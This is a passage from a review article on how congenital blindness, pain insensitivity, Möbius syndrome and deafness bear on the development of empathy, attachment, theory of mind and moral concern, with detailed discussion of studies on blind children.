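# Moral and Social Development in People Born with Atypical Bodies and Senses

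## What a missing channel can and cannot show about values

Moral and social development is how children come to understand other people, care what happens to them and judge actions right or wrong. Most accounts describe infants who see faces, hear voices, feel pain and enjoy being held. But a small number of people are blind or deaf from birth, never feel pain, or have a paralysed face and have never smiled. Psychologists and neurologists have studied such people, often to learn about perception, and their findings also bear on where concern for others comes from.

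One account of that concern starts from innate reward. An innate reward is a signal that makes an experience good or bad for the learner and comes from the genome, not from learning. A burn hurts and an embrace soothes without the child being taught that they should. The brain's reward circuitry computes these signals and uses them to shape what the child learns. A baby who finds comfort in other people comes to want their company. The account also holds that the baby eventually comes to care about their welfare, but this step is contentious.

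A channel is a bodily or sensory route by which social signals reach a person or leave them. For example, sight lets a baby see a parent's smile, and the facial muscles let the baby smile back. If caring about others grows out of innate rewards that the body delivers, what happens when a person is born without one of these channels?

Human development is the best-documented case of a learning process that leads to concern for others. People who study the values of AI systems took an interest in people born without a channel such as sight, because their development shows how much input that process can lose and still lead to such concern. Quintin Pope, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), used blindness to argue that the process can lose a good deal of input.

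### The conditions

Five kinds of congenital condition, meaning conditions present from birth, supply most of the evidence.

- Congenital blindness removes the sight of faces, gazes and gestures, and affects a few children in every ten thousand.
- Congenital insensitivity to pain, an inherited failure of the nerve cells that detect harm, affects about one person in a million by the estimate in GeneReviews' *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview*, which rests on fewer than thirty known cases in the United Kingdom.
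- A shortage of the thin nerve fibres that carry gentle touch and news of the body's internal state occurs in a few inherited disorders too rare for a good prevalence figure, one of which geneticists traced in a large family in northern Sweden.
- Möbius syndrome, in which the nerves that drive the facial muscles and the sideways movement of the eyes are missing or underdeveloped, occurs in about one in 250,000 live births, according to De Stefani, Ardizzi and colleagues (2019), in *Children with facial paralysis due to Moebius syndrome exhibit reduced autonomic modulation*.
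- Congenital deafness affects on the order of one child in a thousand and often delays a first language, while deafness combined with blindness from birth is far rarer.

### Empathy, sympathy and moral motivation

"Caring about others" covers several abilities, and a missing channel might impair one without affecting the rest. Affective empathy is feeling something in response to another person's feeling. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels, whether or not one feels anything in response. The review *Therapeutic modulation of empathy* treats the two as separable because they rely on partly different brain networks and either can be impaired while the other stays intact. A study that reports a single empathy score can therefore obscure which ability is affected.

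Sharing a feeling is also different from wanting to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* distinguishes emotional contagion, as when one newborn's crying sets off another's, from personal distress, in which someone else's suffering makes the observer feel bad. Neither involves concern for the sufferer, as sympathy does. Sympathy may not need a matching emotion, since a detached recognition that someone is in need might be enough to produce it. Zaki (2016), in *Empathy*, likewise lists the motivation to help as a separate component from sharing and understanding feelings. So a person who cannot share someone else's pain might still want it to stop.

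Moral judgement, or deciding what is right or wrong, is similarly distinct from moral motivation, or caring enough to act on that judgement. The two usually go together, but philosophers have long argued about the "amoralist", whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes as an apparently rational person who makes moral judgements and remains indifferent to them. An interviewer who reads a child a story and asks whether the character did wrong is measuring judgement, and the child could have learned the approved answers from conversation. Such an interview barely measures motivation, which innate rewards are supposed to supply.

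### The false-belief task

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what other people believe, want and know. Its standard test is the false-belief task, which checks whether a child understands that someone can hold a belief the child knows to be wrong. In a well-known version, the experimenter acts out a scene with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves. While she is gone, Anne moves the ball to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where she will look for the ball. To pass, the child must say "the basket", where Sally believes the ball is, rather than "the box", where it really is.

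Children begin to pass the false-belief task at about four, but what passing shows is less settled. In a true-belief version, Sally watches the move and so knows where the ball is. Children under four get this right, but those who have just learned to pass the false-belief task often get it wrong, and many go on doing so until they are eight or older. *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* (Schidelko and Rakoczy, 2025) compares two explanations. One is that these children have no real concept of belief and follow a rule of thumb that whoever cannot see the object will look in the wrong place. The other is that the question confuses them because its answer is so obvious, and they look for a catch. Schidelko and Rakoczy gave modified tasks to 165 children aged four to seven. The failures disappeared, even in conditions where the rule of thumb should still have misled the children,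 which favours the view that four-year-olds do reason about beliefs.

The task also requires a child to set aside what she knows. In *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021) tested 230 children aged three to six and found that the younger ones passed as often as the older ones when the task did not require this. The task is usually presented as a short play with dolls and a narrator. A blind child cannot watch the dolls, and a deaf child with little language may not follow the story.

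One remedy is a control task that is as hard as the false-belief task but doesn't involve anyone's beliefs. The Transmitter's article *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes one that Debbie Zaitchik devised in 1990. Sally takes a Polaroid photograph while the ball is in the basket, Anne moves the ball, and the child has to say where the ball will be in the picture. A child who answers correctly about the photograph but not about the belief has trouble specifically with understanding minds. Failing both tasks suggests that the trouble lies with the story, the memory load or the format.

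### Embodied simulation

The conditions also provide a test of one theory of empathy, embodied simulation. This is the hypothesis that we understand others' feelings or actions by partly re-creating them in our own body or in the brain systems that control it. The idea dates back at least to the German philosopher Theodor Lipps, who wrote in 1907 that seeing an angry face triggers an instinctive tendency to imitate it. In his view, the observer does not notice this tendency and so seems to see the anger in the other person's face.

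Modern support comes largely from brain recordings. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* (Bastiaansen, Thioux and Keysers, 2009) reviews studies in which watching others act or receive a touch activated brain regions that are also active when people make similar movements or feel similar sensations. *The Role of Sensorimotor Processes in Pain Empathy* (Riečanský and Lamm, 2019) reports that witnessing an injury engages the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, both of which also respond to one's own pain. It often engages the regions for touch and movement too.

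This overlap is weak evidence that anyone needs the simulation. The shared pain regions may respond to anything intense or striking, as Riečanský and Lamm acknowledge, and the studies are mostly correlational. Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza also point out in *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* (2020) that an observer's motor system might react to an expression only after the visual system has recognised it. In *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (2021), Ostarek and Bottini criticise a "consistency fallacy" in this field, in which researchers count a result as support for simulation because it fits, without asking whether it would fit the rival theory equally well.

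People born without the abilities that simulation would rely on offer a sharper test of the theory. *Degenerate pathway for processing smile and other emotional expressions* predicts that even a partial inability to move the face from birth should somehow limit the re-creation of other people's expressions. If people with such facial paralysis read faces normally, that would be a serious problem for the theory, at least in its strong form.

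### When the ability is intact

When people who lack a bodily process still perform normally, how much this counts against a theory depends on the role the process has in that theory. Ostarek and Bottini distinguish three possibilities: the process may be strictly necessary for an ability, so that nobody could have the ability without it; it may be dispensable but still contribute in people who have it; or it may contribute nothing. Normal performance without the process rules out only the first possibility.

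People born without arms have never made an ordinary arm movement and cannot covertly imitate one. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023) compared eight of them with 27 controls. When an actress mimed familiar actions such as playing the guitar, the two groups recognised them equally well. When the actions were reduced to a few moving dots marking the positions of the joints, the people without arms did worse with arm actions than with leg actions, relative to the controls. Covert imitation seems unnecessary for recognising actions in everyday conditions but useful when the picture is poor, much as lip-reading helps a hearing person in a noisy room.

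An intact ability may also rely on a different channel from the missing one. People without arms have still seen many arms move, so their success is evidence against the need for *motor* simulation, but some other kind may still be necessary. Ostarek and Bottini therefore recommend studying concepts that people can acquire through only one sense, and their main example is colour.

Social reward, unlike colour, comes through several senses. An infant receives comfort through touch, warmth, voice and sight, often all at once. If a blind child grows up caring about other people, this shows that caring does not require sight. It shows very little about whether caring requires some kind of innate social reward, because the child still had every other source of comfort. Testing that would require a person with all of these channels closed. Deafblindness comes closest, but it leaves touch intact.

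### When the ability is impaired

If a group with a missing channel does badly on a test of empathy, the missing channel may be the cause, but the underlying condition has often done other damage that could also explain the score. In people with insensitivity to pain, the other damage varies greatly with the gene involved. GeneReviews reports that intellect is typically normal in people with mutations in SCN9A or PRDM12, while a majority of those with mutations in NTRK1 have intellectual disability, often with hyperactivity and impulsiveness in childhood. Even the SCN9A form doesn't isolate the effect of missing pain, because people who have it usually cannot smell either.

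People with Möbius syndrome often have visual and perceptual problems. Vannuscorps and colleagues therefore tested whether their participants could recognise individual faces and hear emotion in a voice, as well as read facial expressions. Someone who does poorly on all three tests probably has a difficulty that goes beyond facial paralysis.

Caregivers' responses to the child are another possible cause. A baby who cannot smile back may receive fewer smiles. GeneReviews notes that a significant number of parents whose children feel no pain come under suspicion of abuse because of the children's bitten fingers and unexplained fractures. If development suffers this way, the missing channel does matter, but only through other people's behaviour, and informed parents might prevent much of the harm.

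The fault may also lie in the test. The doll version of the false-belief task is one example, and any empathy test built on photographs is useless for a blind participant. The problem is subtler when researchers ask a person who has never felt pain to rate how much an injury hurts, because a low rating might reflect either indifference or ignorance of what such injuries are like.

### Birth, later loss and small samples

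Someone who goes blind at forty saw faces throughout infancy, and early sight has a lasting effect on how people think. *Adults' spatial scaling of tactile maps* reports that people who lost their sight late tend to solve spatial problems by visualising, while people blind from early on rely more on words or remembered movement. The question about innate reward concerns development, so testing whether a channel is necessary requires people who have lacked it from birth or very near it. Later loss can reveal only whether an adult still uses the channel.

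Birth conditions have their own drawback as evidence because, as Ostarek and Bottini stress, a newborn's brain can reorganise in ways that an adult's cannot. In people born blind, for example, the regions that normally handle vision come to respond to language. People born with such conditions may therefore reach a normal outcome by an unusual route.

Möbius syndrome is rare, so studies of it are small. De Stefani and colleagues measured bodily responses to emotional faces in 13 children with the syndrome, and Vannuscorps and colleagues tested 11 people. One person who does something perfectly well without a channel is still enough to refute the claim that nobody can, so Vannuscorps and colleagues analysed each participant separately.

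Studies of a handful of people cannot show how much a channel contributes on average, though, or distinguish a slight deficit from none. In their research on people born without arms, for example, Vannuscorps and Caramazza had earlier tested five of the eight participants and concluded that vision alone was enough even for the moving dots, because two of the five did slightly better with arm actions than with leg actions. They changed that conclusion after testing three more people.

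## Born blind: smiling, attachment and autism-like traits

A baby who is born blind never sees a parent's face, meets the parent's eyes or watches a smile appear. The baby also cannot follow the parent's gaze to a toy so that both attend to it together. Some researchers suppose that infants have an innate detector for eye contact. If they do, a blind infant's detector receives no visual input. The baby can still hear the parent's voice, smell the parent, and feel being touched, held and rocked.

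Few children with poor sight are totally blind. *Joint engagement and attachment patterns in infants with visual impairments* (Urqueta Alfaro, 2015) cites a World Health Organization estimate of 19 million visually impaired children under 15, of whom about 1.4 million are blind. Many studies mix blind and partially sighted children, though children who see even a little often develop quite differently from those who see nothing.

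### Fraiberg's ten infants

The American psychoanalyst Selma Fraiberg observed ten blind infants and published her findings during the 1970s. By their fourth week, these babies smiled at their mother's voice, about when sighted babies start smiling at people. Sighted babies smiled almost automatically when a caregiver's face appeared, whereas the blind babies needed a lot of talking to and still did not smile regularly. Vigorous touch and movement were best at getting them to smile. Preisler likewise found in 1990 that visually impaired babies of three to six months smiled most readily during songs and games that involved touching their bodies.

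Fraiberg also looked for signs of attachment, the bond that leads an infant to single out a main caregiver and seek that person when frightened. At five to eight months, the blind infants explored their parents' faces with their hands more often than strangers'. They disliked touching a stranger's face and calmed down when they could return to a parent's. Between seven and fifteen months, they began to avoid unfamiliar people, as sighted infants do, especially when a stranger held them. They rarely frowned at strangers, but they cried, struggled and sought their mothers.

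Other signs came late. Sighted infants reach for their mother at about 5 months, but Fraiberg's blind infants did so between 10 and 16 months. They started to protest at separation between 11 and 22 months, roughly half a year later than sighted infants. Fraiberg thought the reaching came late because a sighted baby reaches for a mother she can see, while a blind baby must first understand that the voice she hears belongs to a person who can be touched and who still exists when silent. Urqueta Alfaro reports that later researchers explained the late protest in the same way. On this account, the delays are poor evidence of how much the child cares for the mother.

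One of the infants, whom Fraiberg called Robbie, took these steps in quick succession. Barbara Miles, a teacher of deafblind people, retells his case in Shared Vision's *Talking the Language of the Hands to the Hands*. At ten months Robbie first explored an object with his fingers, having only banged, dropped or thrown things before. About three weeks later he reached for an object he could only hear, and three days after that he crept for the first time.

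### Reading the hands

Fraiberg noticed that the babies' hands often expressed what a sighted baby's face and eyes express. A blind baby whose face looked blank might be moving its fingers excitedly at the sound of a voice. Parents who watched only the face could easily think the baby was uninterested in them. According to Miles, when mothers missed these hand signals, the relationship often broke down. Fraiberg taught mothers to look for the signals, which helped them keep up the back-and-forth exchanges that most parents sustain through smiles and eye contact.

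All ten infants received this kind of help, and in their first two years they became attached to their parents much as sighted children do. In her clinical work, Fraiberg also met older blind children who did not show attachment and whose families had received no help. The contrast suggests that much of the danger in blindness comes from how other people respond to it. But it is weak evidence that the training worked, because Fraiberg did not assign families to receive help or not, and families whose children were already in difficulty were presumably more likely to come to a clinic.

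More recent work uses the Strange Situation, a standard test in which researchers watch how an infant reacts when the caregiver leaves a room and returns. A secure infant seeks the caregiver and is soon comforted. Researchers using the usual scoring can misread blind infants, because one who lowers its face to listen may look as if it is avoiding its mother. Urqueta Alfaro added instructions that made the events easier for the infants to perceive, and tested 20 visually impaired infants who had no other disabilities. In the younger group 56% were securely attached, and in the older group 70% were, which is similar to the rates in sighted samples.

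In an earlier, less encouraging study, Salvo and colleagues tested 27 visually impaired children. They classified ten as insecurely attached and did not mention any secure ones. But 79% of the children had additional disabilities, as did all six whose signals were too faint to classify. Poor sight alone evidently does not prevent a secure bond, but most of the evidence on totally blind infants still comes from small observational studies like Fraiberg's.

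### Facial expressions

A blind child cannot learn to smile by watching others do it. To find out whether people need to learn this way, David Matsumoto and Bob Willingham compared athletes' faces in photographs of the judo competition at the 2004 Games. About half of the athletes were blind, and half of those had been blind since birth, according to Scientific American's *Blind athletes provide clues about the nature of our emotions*. Judo suits the question because a silver medallist has just lost the final, while gold and bronze medallists have just won their last match.

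Winners tended to smile broadly, with the pattern of muscle activity that accompanies real happiness. Silver medallists more often gave a polite, "fake" smile or showed contempt or disgust. The expressions of athletes born blind were practically identical to those of sighted athletes in both situations. According to *Affect in the dark* (Domenici, Collignon and Lettieri, 2025), the only differences were "blindisms", repetitive movements such as eye-rolling that are common among blind people.

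Matsumoto and Willingham acknowledged that friends and relatives could have taught the blind athletes to smile through words and praise. That seems more plausible for the loser's polite smile, which follows a social convention, than for the winner's. But praise can't explain a baby's first smile, because it can only come afterward.

Researchers at the University of Geneva reviewed 21 studies published between 1932 and 2015 and reached a similar conclusion. When people born blind feel an emotion, their faces move in the same patterns as those of sighted people. They have more trouble posing an emotion on request, particularly with getting the intensity right. Edouard Gentaz, one of the reviewers, told HowStuffWorks (*Blind People Don't Always Have the Same Facial Expressions as Sighted People*, 2017) that sighted children can practise, for instance in front of a mirror, and blind children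 cannot. In an experiment by Roch-Levecq, described by Domenici and colleagues, blind children posed fear, happiness, sadness and anger. Sighted adults found their expressions harder to identify than those of sighted children, especially fear and happiness.

The spontaneous expressions of blind and sighted people match less closely in childhood. Several studies found that blind children used a narrower range of expressions than sighted children, and a 1941 study by Thompson found that they smiled less as they grew older. One possible reason is that smiling is less rewarding for a blind child, who never sees anyone smile back.

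People born blind can also hear smiles in speech. In 2021 Arias and colleagues played congenitally blind people sentences altered to mimic the effect of smiling on the voice. The listeners detected the smiles about as accurately as sighted people did, and their facial muscles responded similarly. Embodied simulation predicts this muscle response, but the study does not show that it helped anyone recognise the smiles. The result does suggest that people can link the sound of a smile with their own face without ever seeing a smile, whether they learn the link or are born with it.

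### How common are autism-like traits?

Autism is a developmental condition involving difficulties with social interaction and communication, along with restricted or repetitive behaviour. Pili, Zolo and colleagues (2021), in *Autism and Visual impairment*, trace its link with blindness to 1956, when Keeler described autism-like behaviour in five preschool children. All five were totally blind from retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of babies born very early. According to *Visual Autism*, they belonged to a group of 60 such children, many of whom had milder autism-like traits.

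The psychologist Peter Hobson and his colleagues later studied the question more systematically. In 1997 they assessed 24 congenitally blind children aged three to nine with no known neurological damage, and about one in five met the criterion for autism. In another study they compared nine congenitally blind children with nine sighted autistic children of similar age and verbal ability, and found a similar range of clinical features in both groups.

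In Europe, 1 to 2% of sighted children have autism. *Autistic-Like Features in Visually Impaired Children*, a 2020 review by Molinaro, Micheletti and colleagues, reports that published rates for visually impaired children range from 2% to 50%. Most of the figures below come from this review, and those from a school for the blind that Jure and colleagues studied come from *Autism Pathogenesis*.

| Children assessed | Number | Share with autism |
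|---|---|---|
| Congenitally blind, no other impairment | 17 | 23.5% |
| Congenitally blind, no neurological damage (the 1997 study) | 24 | 20.8% |
| Leber's congenital amaurosis, an inherited disease of the retina | 24 | 17%, all mild or moderate |
| Underdeveloped optic nerves, some with related brain malformations | 83 | 34% |
| Pupils at a school for the blind, congenitally blind | 25 | 72% |
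| Pupils at the same school, partial or later blindness | 13 | 8% |
| Visual impairment from damage to the eye or optic nerve | 59 | 8.4% |
| Visual impairment from damage to the brain | 214 | 2.8% |

The rates vary partly because the samples differ. A special school is likely to enrol children with more severe difficulties, so the 72% probably overstates the rate among congenitally blind children in general. The two studies that excluded children with other impairments are more informative about blindness itself, but together they cover only 41 children.

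### Brain damage, missing shared attention or the wrong test?

Many causes of blindness also affect the brain. For example, extreme prematurity can injure both the retina and the brain. *Challenges and Successful Pedagogical Strategies* cites a Swedish study of children born extremely early, in which nearly two-thirds of those who were totally blind had autism. All of the autistic children also had an intellectual disability. Garcia-Filion and colleagues found that autism-like features were common among children with underdeveloped optic nerves, including some with only one affected eye. A child with one good eye can see faces, so a lack of sight cannot easily explain that child's traits.

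But it is hard to attribute all the traits to brain damage, because about a fifth of the children selected for having none met the criteria for autism, which is above the ordinary rate. Doctors might have missed subtle damage in these children. If brain damage explained the traits, autism should also be more common when the visual impairment itself comes from brain damage, but the table shows that it is less common. This comparison is imperfect, because brain damage often leaves a child with some useful sight. Jure and colleagues found that blindness from birth predicted autism at the school, while its medical cause did not.

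The main alternative is that blind children miss out on shared attention, in which a child and an adult attend to the same thing and each knows that the other is attending to it. Sighted infants do this largely by looking back and forth between the object and the other person. Through shared attention, they learn words and learn that other people have their own views about things. Dale and Salt found that fewer than a third of children with profound visual impairment, aged 28 to 40 months, could share their interest in a toy or an event. Over 80% of sighted children could, as could a similar share of children with severe but not profound impairment, so even a little sight apparently helps a lot.

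Touch and sound can also support shared attention. All the infants in Urqueta Alfaro's study shared attention with their caregivers during half an hour of play, and they did so for more of the time at 18 months than at 12. Infants with poorer contrast sensitivity spent less time doing so.

Studying sighted infants of blind parents helps to separate the role of shared attention from that of eye contact, because these infants can see but their main caregiver does not look back at them in the usual way. *The importance of the eyes* followed five such infants and found no autism-like behaviour. Birkbeck's *Infants of blind parents pay less attention to eyes* describes a later study of 14, who paid less attention to adults' eyes than other infants did but had advanced visual attention and memory at eight months. Growing up with less eye contact from a parent therefore does not seem to produce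 autistic traits. But these infants still saw faces and made eye contact with other people, so they missed far less than a blind child does.

The diagnosis may also be wrong in some cases. The most common autism scales include items that depend on sight, such as eye contact, pointing and reactions to visual things, and a blind child will score badly on these. Other behaviours may have a different purpose in a blind child. Repeating someone's words can keep a conversation going, and constant questions can be a sensible way to find out what is happening in the room.

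When Fazzi and colleagues assessed the 24 children with Leber's congenital amaurosis in the table, they dropped the item on visual responsiveness, which is unfair to blind children. Twenty scored as not autistic, but nearly all the children still had some restricted interests or rituals and some difficulty relating to other people. In 2024 Dale and colleagues published an observational autism assessment that they had adapted and validated for visually impaired children, which should make future estimates of autism rates more reliable. Better tests have already made a difference in research on theory of mind, where blind children's apparent delay shrinks or disappears on tasks that do not rely on sight.

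These findings suggest that autism-like traits in children born blind have more than one cause. Brain damage probably accounts for many of the severe cases, especially those with intellectual disability. A lack of shared attention better explains the traits in otherwise healthy children, and unsuitable tests inflate the numbers in both groups.

### What happens as the children grow

Some children with profound visual impairment stop progressing or lose communication skills between about 15 and 27 months, which clinicians call a developmental setback. Molinaro and colleagues report that children with more brain lesions on scans had greater setbacks, which again suggests that blindness is not the only cause.

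Many blind children later lose their autism-like traits. Hobson and Lee's 2010 follow-up study indicated that the traits can be reversible, unlike those of most sighted autistic children. *Autism Pathogenesis* reports that such recoveries happened after the age of ten and were not limited to the most able children, whereas among sighted autistic people they appear to be. Domenici and colleagues note that blind children also typically overcome their early language difficulties by school age, and other researchers have described them as socially responsive and keen to take part.

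This kind of recovery is easier to explain if the children had social motivation all along, and needed more time and language to find ways of acting on it, than if their traits came from a permanent loss of that motivation. The children remained blind, so whatever helped them must have come through their other senses.

Children born blind also seem able to form secure early bonds. Ardito and colleagues interviewed 15 blind adults about their childhood relationships, and 11 described their mothers as markedly controlling or overprotective. Yet the share of participants with a secure outlook on attachment was similar to that among sighted people at low risk of mental illness. Participants described the control as encouraging when it came with affection.

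### Emotion in the body

Sight may also influence where people feel their emotions. Lettieri, Calce and colleagues, in *Visual experience shapes bodily representation of emotion*, tested 20 people who went blind early, 20 who went blind later and 20 sighted people in blindfolds. Each participant explored a mannequin by touch and used a finger to mark where they usually felt increased activity during each of 30 emotions, from tenderness to despair. A camera recorded the finger's path, which the researchers turned into a map for each emotion.

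Sighted people marked the stomach more than early-blind people did, and the longer someone had been blind, the less they marked it. Blind people gave more weight to the mouth and hands. For love, sighted people concentrated on the stomach, while both blind groups favoured the chest and face. For aggressiveness, blind people consistently chose the mouth, while sighted people marked almost the whole body.

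The sighted group was probably not just repeating figures of speech such as "butterflies in the stomach", because all 60 participants were native French speakers and the blind participants had presumably heard the same expressions. Blind people also don't seem to be worse at sensing the inside of the body. In a 2023 study by Radziun and colleagues, they perceived their own heartbeats more accurately than sighted people did.

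Lettieri and colleagues conclude that seeing other people's emotional reactions partly shapes how we represent our own. Their data fit at least as well with the explanation that living without sight, and relying on the hands and on speech, matters more than never having seen a face. The late-blind participants had spent years watching other people, but their maps still resembled those of the early-blind group more than those of the sighted. The study was also exploratory, and it recorded what people say they feel, which may differ from what their bodies do.

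Evidence on how well blind people recognise emotion in a voice is inconsistent. In 2024 Falagiarda and colleagues found them worse than sighted people at identifying anger and fear, but in 2010 Klinge and colleagues had found them better and faster. Also in 2024, Ben-David and colleagues found no difference between congenitally blind and sighted people in processing emotional speech.

Recognising an emotion is mostly cognitive empathy. Researchers have done far less work on whether blind people share others' feelings or want to help. Domenici and colleagues found only a couple of relevant studies, both suggesting that blind adults have adequate empathy. In one, Fryer and Freeman gave blind people spoken descriptions of emotional film clips and found that the descriptions could strengthen their emotional responses, especially when the voice was human rather than synthetic.

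## Born blind: understanding minds and judging right and wrong

A voice can reveal that someone is frightened, but it often doesn't reveal what that person believes. Sighted children can also use what they see. A girl who watches her brother open a cupboard and frown can guess that he expected to find something else inside. She has also looked into many cupboards herself, so she knows that people find out what is in them by looking. *Neural correlates of theory of mind reasoning in congenitally blind children* (Richardson, Saxe and Bedny, 2023) lists watching others and seeing things for oneself among the ways sight could help a child develop a theory of mind, along with eye contact and shared attention in infancy. Children born blind miss most of this, and psychologists have often tested whether they pass the false-belief task later than other children.

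### Long delays in the early studies

McAlpine and Moore (1995) tested 15 blind children and reported a delay. Other researchers found similar delays over the next decade. *Pragmatic Abilities in Children with Congenital Visual Impairment* (Pijnacker, Vervloed and Steenbergen, 2012) reviews studies in which blind children began to pass between the ages of 7 and 12, rather than at about 4. WonderBaby's *I Feel for You*, an advice page for families of blind children, cites a 1995 study in which the children were often 11 before they passed.

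The early figures are probably too high. If they were right, many blind children would go through most of primary school without understanding that a classmate can be mistaken. *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Green and colleagues used a Smarties tube that held pencils. In this kind of task, the child finds out what is inside and then has to say what someone who hasn't looked would expect. Sighted children have seen such tubes in shops and know that they hold sweets. A blind child may never have learned this, and the question makes little sense to a child who doesn't know it.

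The choice of objects may not explain much of the delay, since Peterson and colleagues argued that familiar household containers made the task little easier for blind children. Richardson and colleagues point out other faults in the early studies, many of which did not check the blind children for other disabilities or lacked a properly matched control group.

### Tasks for ears and hands

In 2010 Brambring and Asbrock published a fairer test, using false-belief tasks that relied on hearing or touch. They tested 45 blind children aged four to ten and 37 sighted children aged three to six. In one task, the experimenter paused a familiar song and the child said what should come next. The song then ended unexpectedly. The experimenter asked what an absent friend would expect after hearing the beginning. The right answer is the usual ending, even though the child has just heard a different one.

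Pijnacker and colleagues describe another of these tasks, which uses six covered wooden boxes. The first five hold a Lego brick, a teaspoon, a brick, a teaspoon and a brick, all easy to recognise by touch. The child expects a teaspoon in the sixth box but finds a clothes peg, and then has to say what a friend would expect there. The child learns the pattern during the test, so it doesn't matter how much of the world he or she has seen.

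Sighted children passed Brambring and Asbrock's tasks reliably at 61 months and blind children at 80 months, a delay of about a year and a half. By age seven, blind children did about as well as sighted ones. Much of the longer delay found in earlier studies therefore probably came from their tasks and choice of children.

Limited eye contact with parents does not seem to explain the remaining delay. In *Theory of mind and executive functions in sighted children of blind parents*, Wysocka, Haman and colleagues (2026) found that sighted children of blind parents did no better or worse on theory-of-mind tasks than children of sighted parents, although those with blind parents could still watch other people.

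### Brain damage, remaining sight and vocabulary

Brain damage is another possible cause of the delays, as it was for autism-like traits. Begeer, Dik and colleagues (2014), in *A New Look at Theory of Mind in Children*, distinguished between children whose blindness came from the eye alone and those whose blindness also had a neural cause. According to *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication*, the delays were more specific to the children with a neural cause, while the other blind children did as well as sighted children.

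But Yang and colleagues found a delay even after excluding children with other disabilities or signs of autism, and those whose blindness came from brain trauma, a brain tumour, encephalitis or premature birth. They compared three groups of children aged seven to ten: sighted children, totally blind children, who had at most a faint perception of light, and legally blind children, who had some useful sight. The false-belief tasks were spoken stories, including one about a thermos cup that turned out to hold sunflower seeds.

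Some of the stories tested whether the children understood second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what someone else believes. For example, Peter may think that Ann thinks the cake is in the drawer. Sighted children usually learn to understand these between the ages of five and eight. Yang and colleagues also measured vocabulary by asking the children to explain words.

| Children aged 7 to 10 | Number | Vocabulary score | False belief (out of 4) | Second-order false belief (out of 4) |
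|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted | 60 | 51.1 | 4.00 | 3.97 |
| Legally blind | 33 | 34.4 | 3.85 | 3.09 |
| Totally blind | 23 | 33.9 | 3.17 | 2.30 |

The legally blind children did better than the totally blind children on the ordinary false-belief tasks, although the two groups had almost the same average age and vocabulary. This is the study's best evidence that sight itself helps, but much of the gap comes from four totally blind seven-year-olds, who averaged only 1.5 out of 4. Totally blind children aged eight to ten averaged about 3.5, and all the blind children aged 11 or over got full marks.

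Yang and colleagues argue that language can compensate for missing sight. In their statistical model, totally blind children with large vocabularies did as well as sighted children, while those with small vocabularies did much worse. The model is unreliable for small vocabularies, because few of the sighted children are likely to have had vocabularies that small. Almost all the sighted children also got full marks, so their scores could hardly vary with vocabulary.

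Comparing the blind children with younger sighted children is more informative because their vocabularies were similar. Yang and colleagues also tested 18 sighted six-year-olds, whose vocabulary scores averaged 32, compared with 36 for the 11 totally blind nine-year-olds. The sighted children scored higher on ordinary false beliefs (4.0 against 3.5), but the blind children scored slightly higher on second-order beliefs (3.0 against 2.6). The totally blind children thus reasoned about beliefs roughly as well as the younger sighted children. Much of the blind children's delay may come from slower language development, with only a small part specific to understanding minds.

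Pijnacker and colleagues' own study supports this reading. They compared 24 visually impaired children aged 6 to 13 with 24 sighted children of similar age and verbal intelligence, and found no reliable difference on tests of first- or second-order beliefs. They also told the children short stories in which someone lied, joked, used a figure of speech or was sarcastic, and asked why the character had said it. The visually impaired children averaged 24.0 out of 30 points and the sighted children 23.7. However, only three of the visually impaired children were totally blind, so the results mainly concern children with poor sight.

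Even the advantage of having some sight seems to fade in adolescence. Yang and colleagues tested whether 166 visually impaired people aged 7 to 19 could recognise a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful or embarrassing without realising it. To do so, a listener must understand what the speaker did not know and how the other person feels. Older participants and those with larger vocabularies did better, but participants with more sight had no advantage once the researchers accounted for age and vocabulary. The study did not include sighted adolescents, so it is unclear whether the visually impaired ones had fully caught up with them.

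### Blind adults in the scanner

Blind people might pass these tests in an unusual way, for example by learning verbal rules about who knows what. Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009), in *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases of Theory of Mind*, looked for signs of this in the brain. When sighted adults think about other people's thoughts, the same regions consistently become active. These are the temporoparietal junction on each side of the brain, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet; the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead; the precuneus, towards the back of the brain's inner surface; and the front part of a long groove in the temporal lobe.

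Bedny and colleagues scanned congenitally blind and sighted adults while they listened to stories. In the first experiment, some stories were about a person's beliefs and others were about physical representations such as photographs, and participants answered true-or-false questions about each. As in the Polaroid task for children, comparing the two kinds of story separates thinking about minds from the general difficulty of keeping track of outdated information.

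The second experiment used stories about beliefs people had formed by seeing or hearing something, stories about bodily sensations such as hunger, and stories without people. This time, participants judged whether each story was positive or negative. The comparison with bodily sensations matters because a brain region might respond to anything that happens inside a person, not just to thoughts.

In both experiments, the blind and sighted adults used the same brain regions, which responded more to beliefs than to photographs or bodily sensations. These regions also responded similarly in the two groups when the belief came from seeing, which the blind participants had never done.

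This last result fits poorly with a strong form of embodied simulation. If we understood what others see partly by re-creating our own experience of seeing, people who have never seen should process such stories differently. Koster-Hale and colleagues tested this again with nine congenitally blind and 13 sighted people. Scientific American's *A Blind Person Understands The Way A Sighted Friend "Sees" The World* describes how the participants listened to stories about someone having an experience that required seeing or hearing. The blind and sighted groups again showed similar responses.

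These experiments cannot show how the regions developed this way. MIT News, reporting on the 2009 study, noted that genes might determine their organisation, or it might depend on other experience, such as language. Bedny and colleagues thought innate factors and experience both contribute, but that the relevant experience is abstract and can come through any sense. For example, a child can learn that Sally is wrong about the ball by watching her or by hearing someone say so.

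### Blind children in the scanner

Blind adults with ordinary brain responses may have taken longer to develop them. To test this, Richardson and colleagues studied children who were blind because of damage to the eye or optic nerve and had no known cognitive or neurological disability. All but one had at most minimal light perception from birth, and the other lost sight between the ages of two and five.

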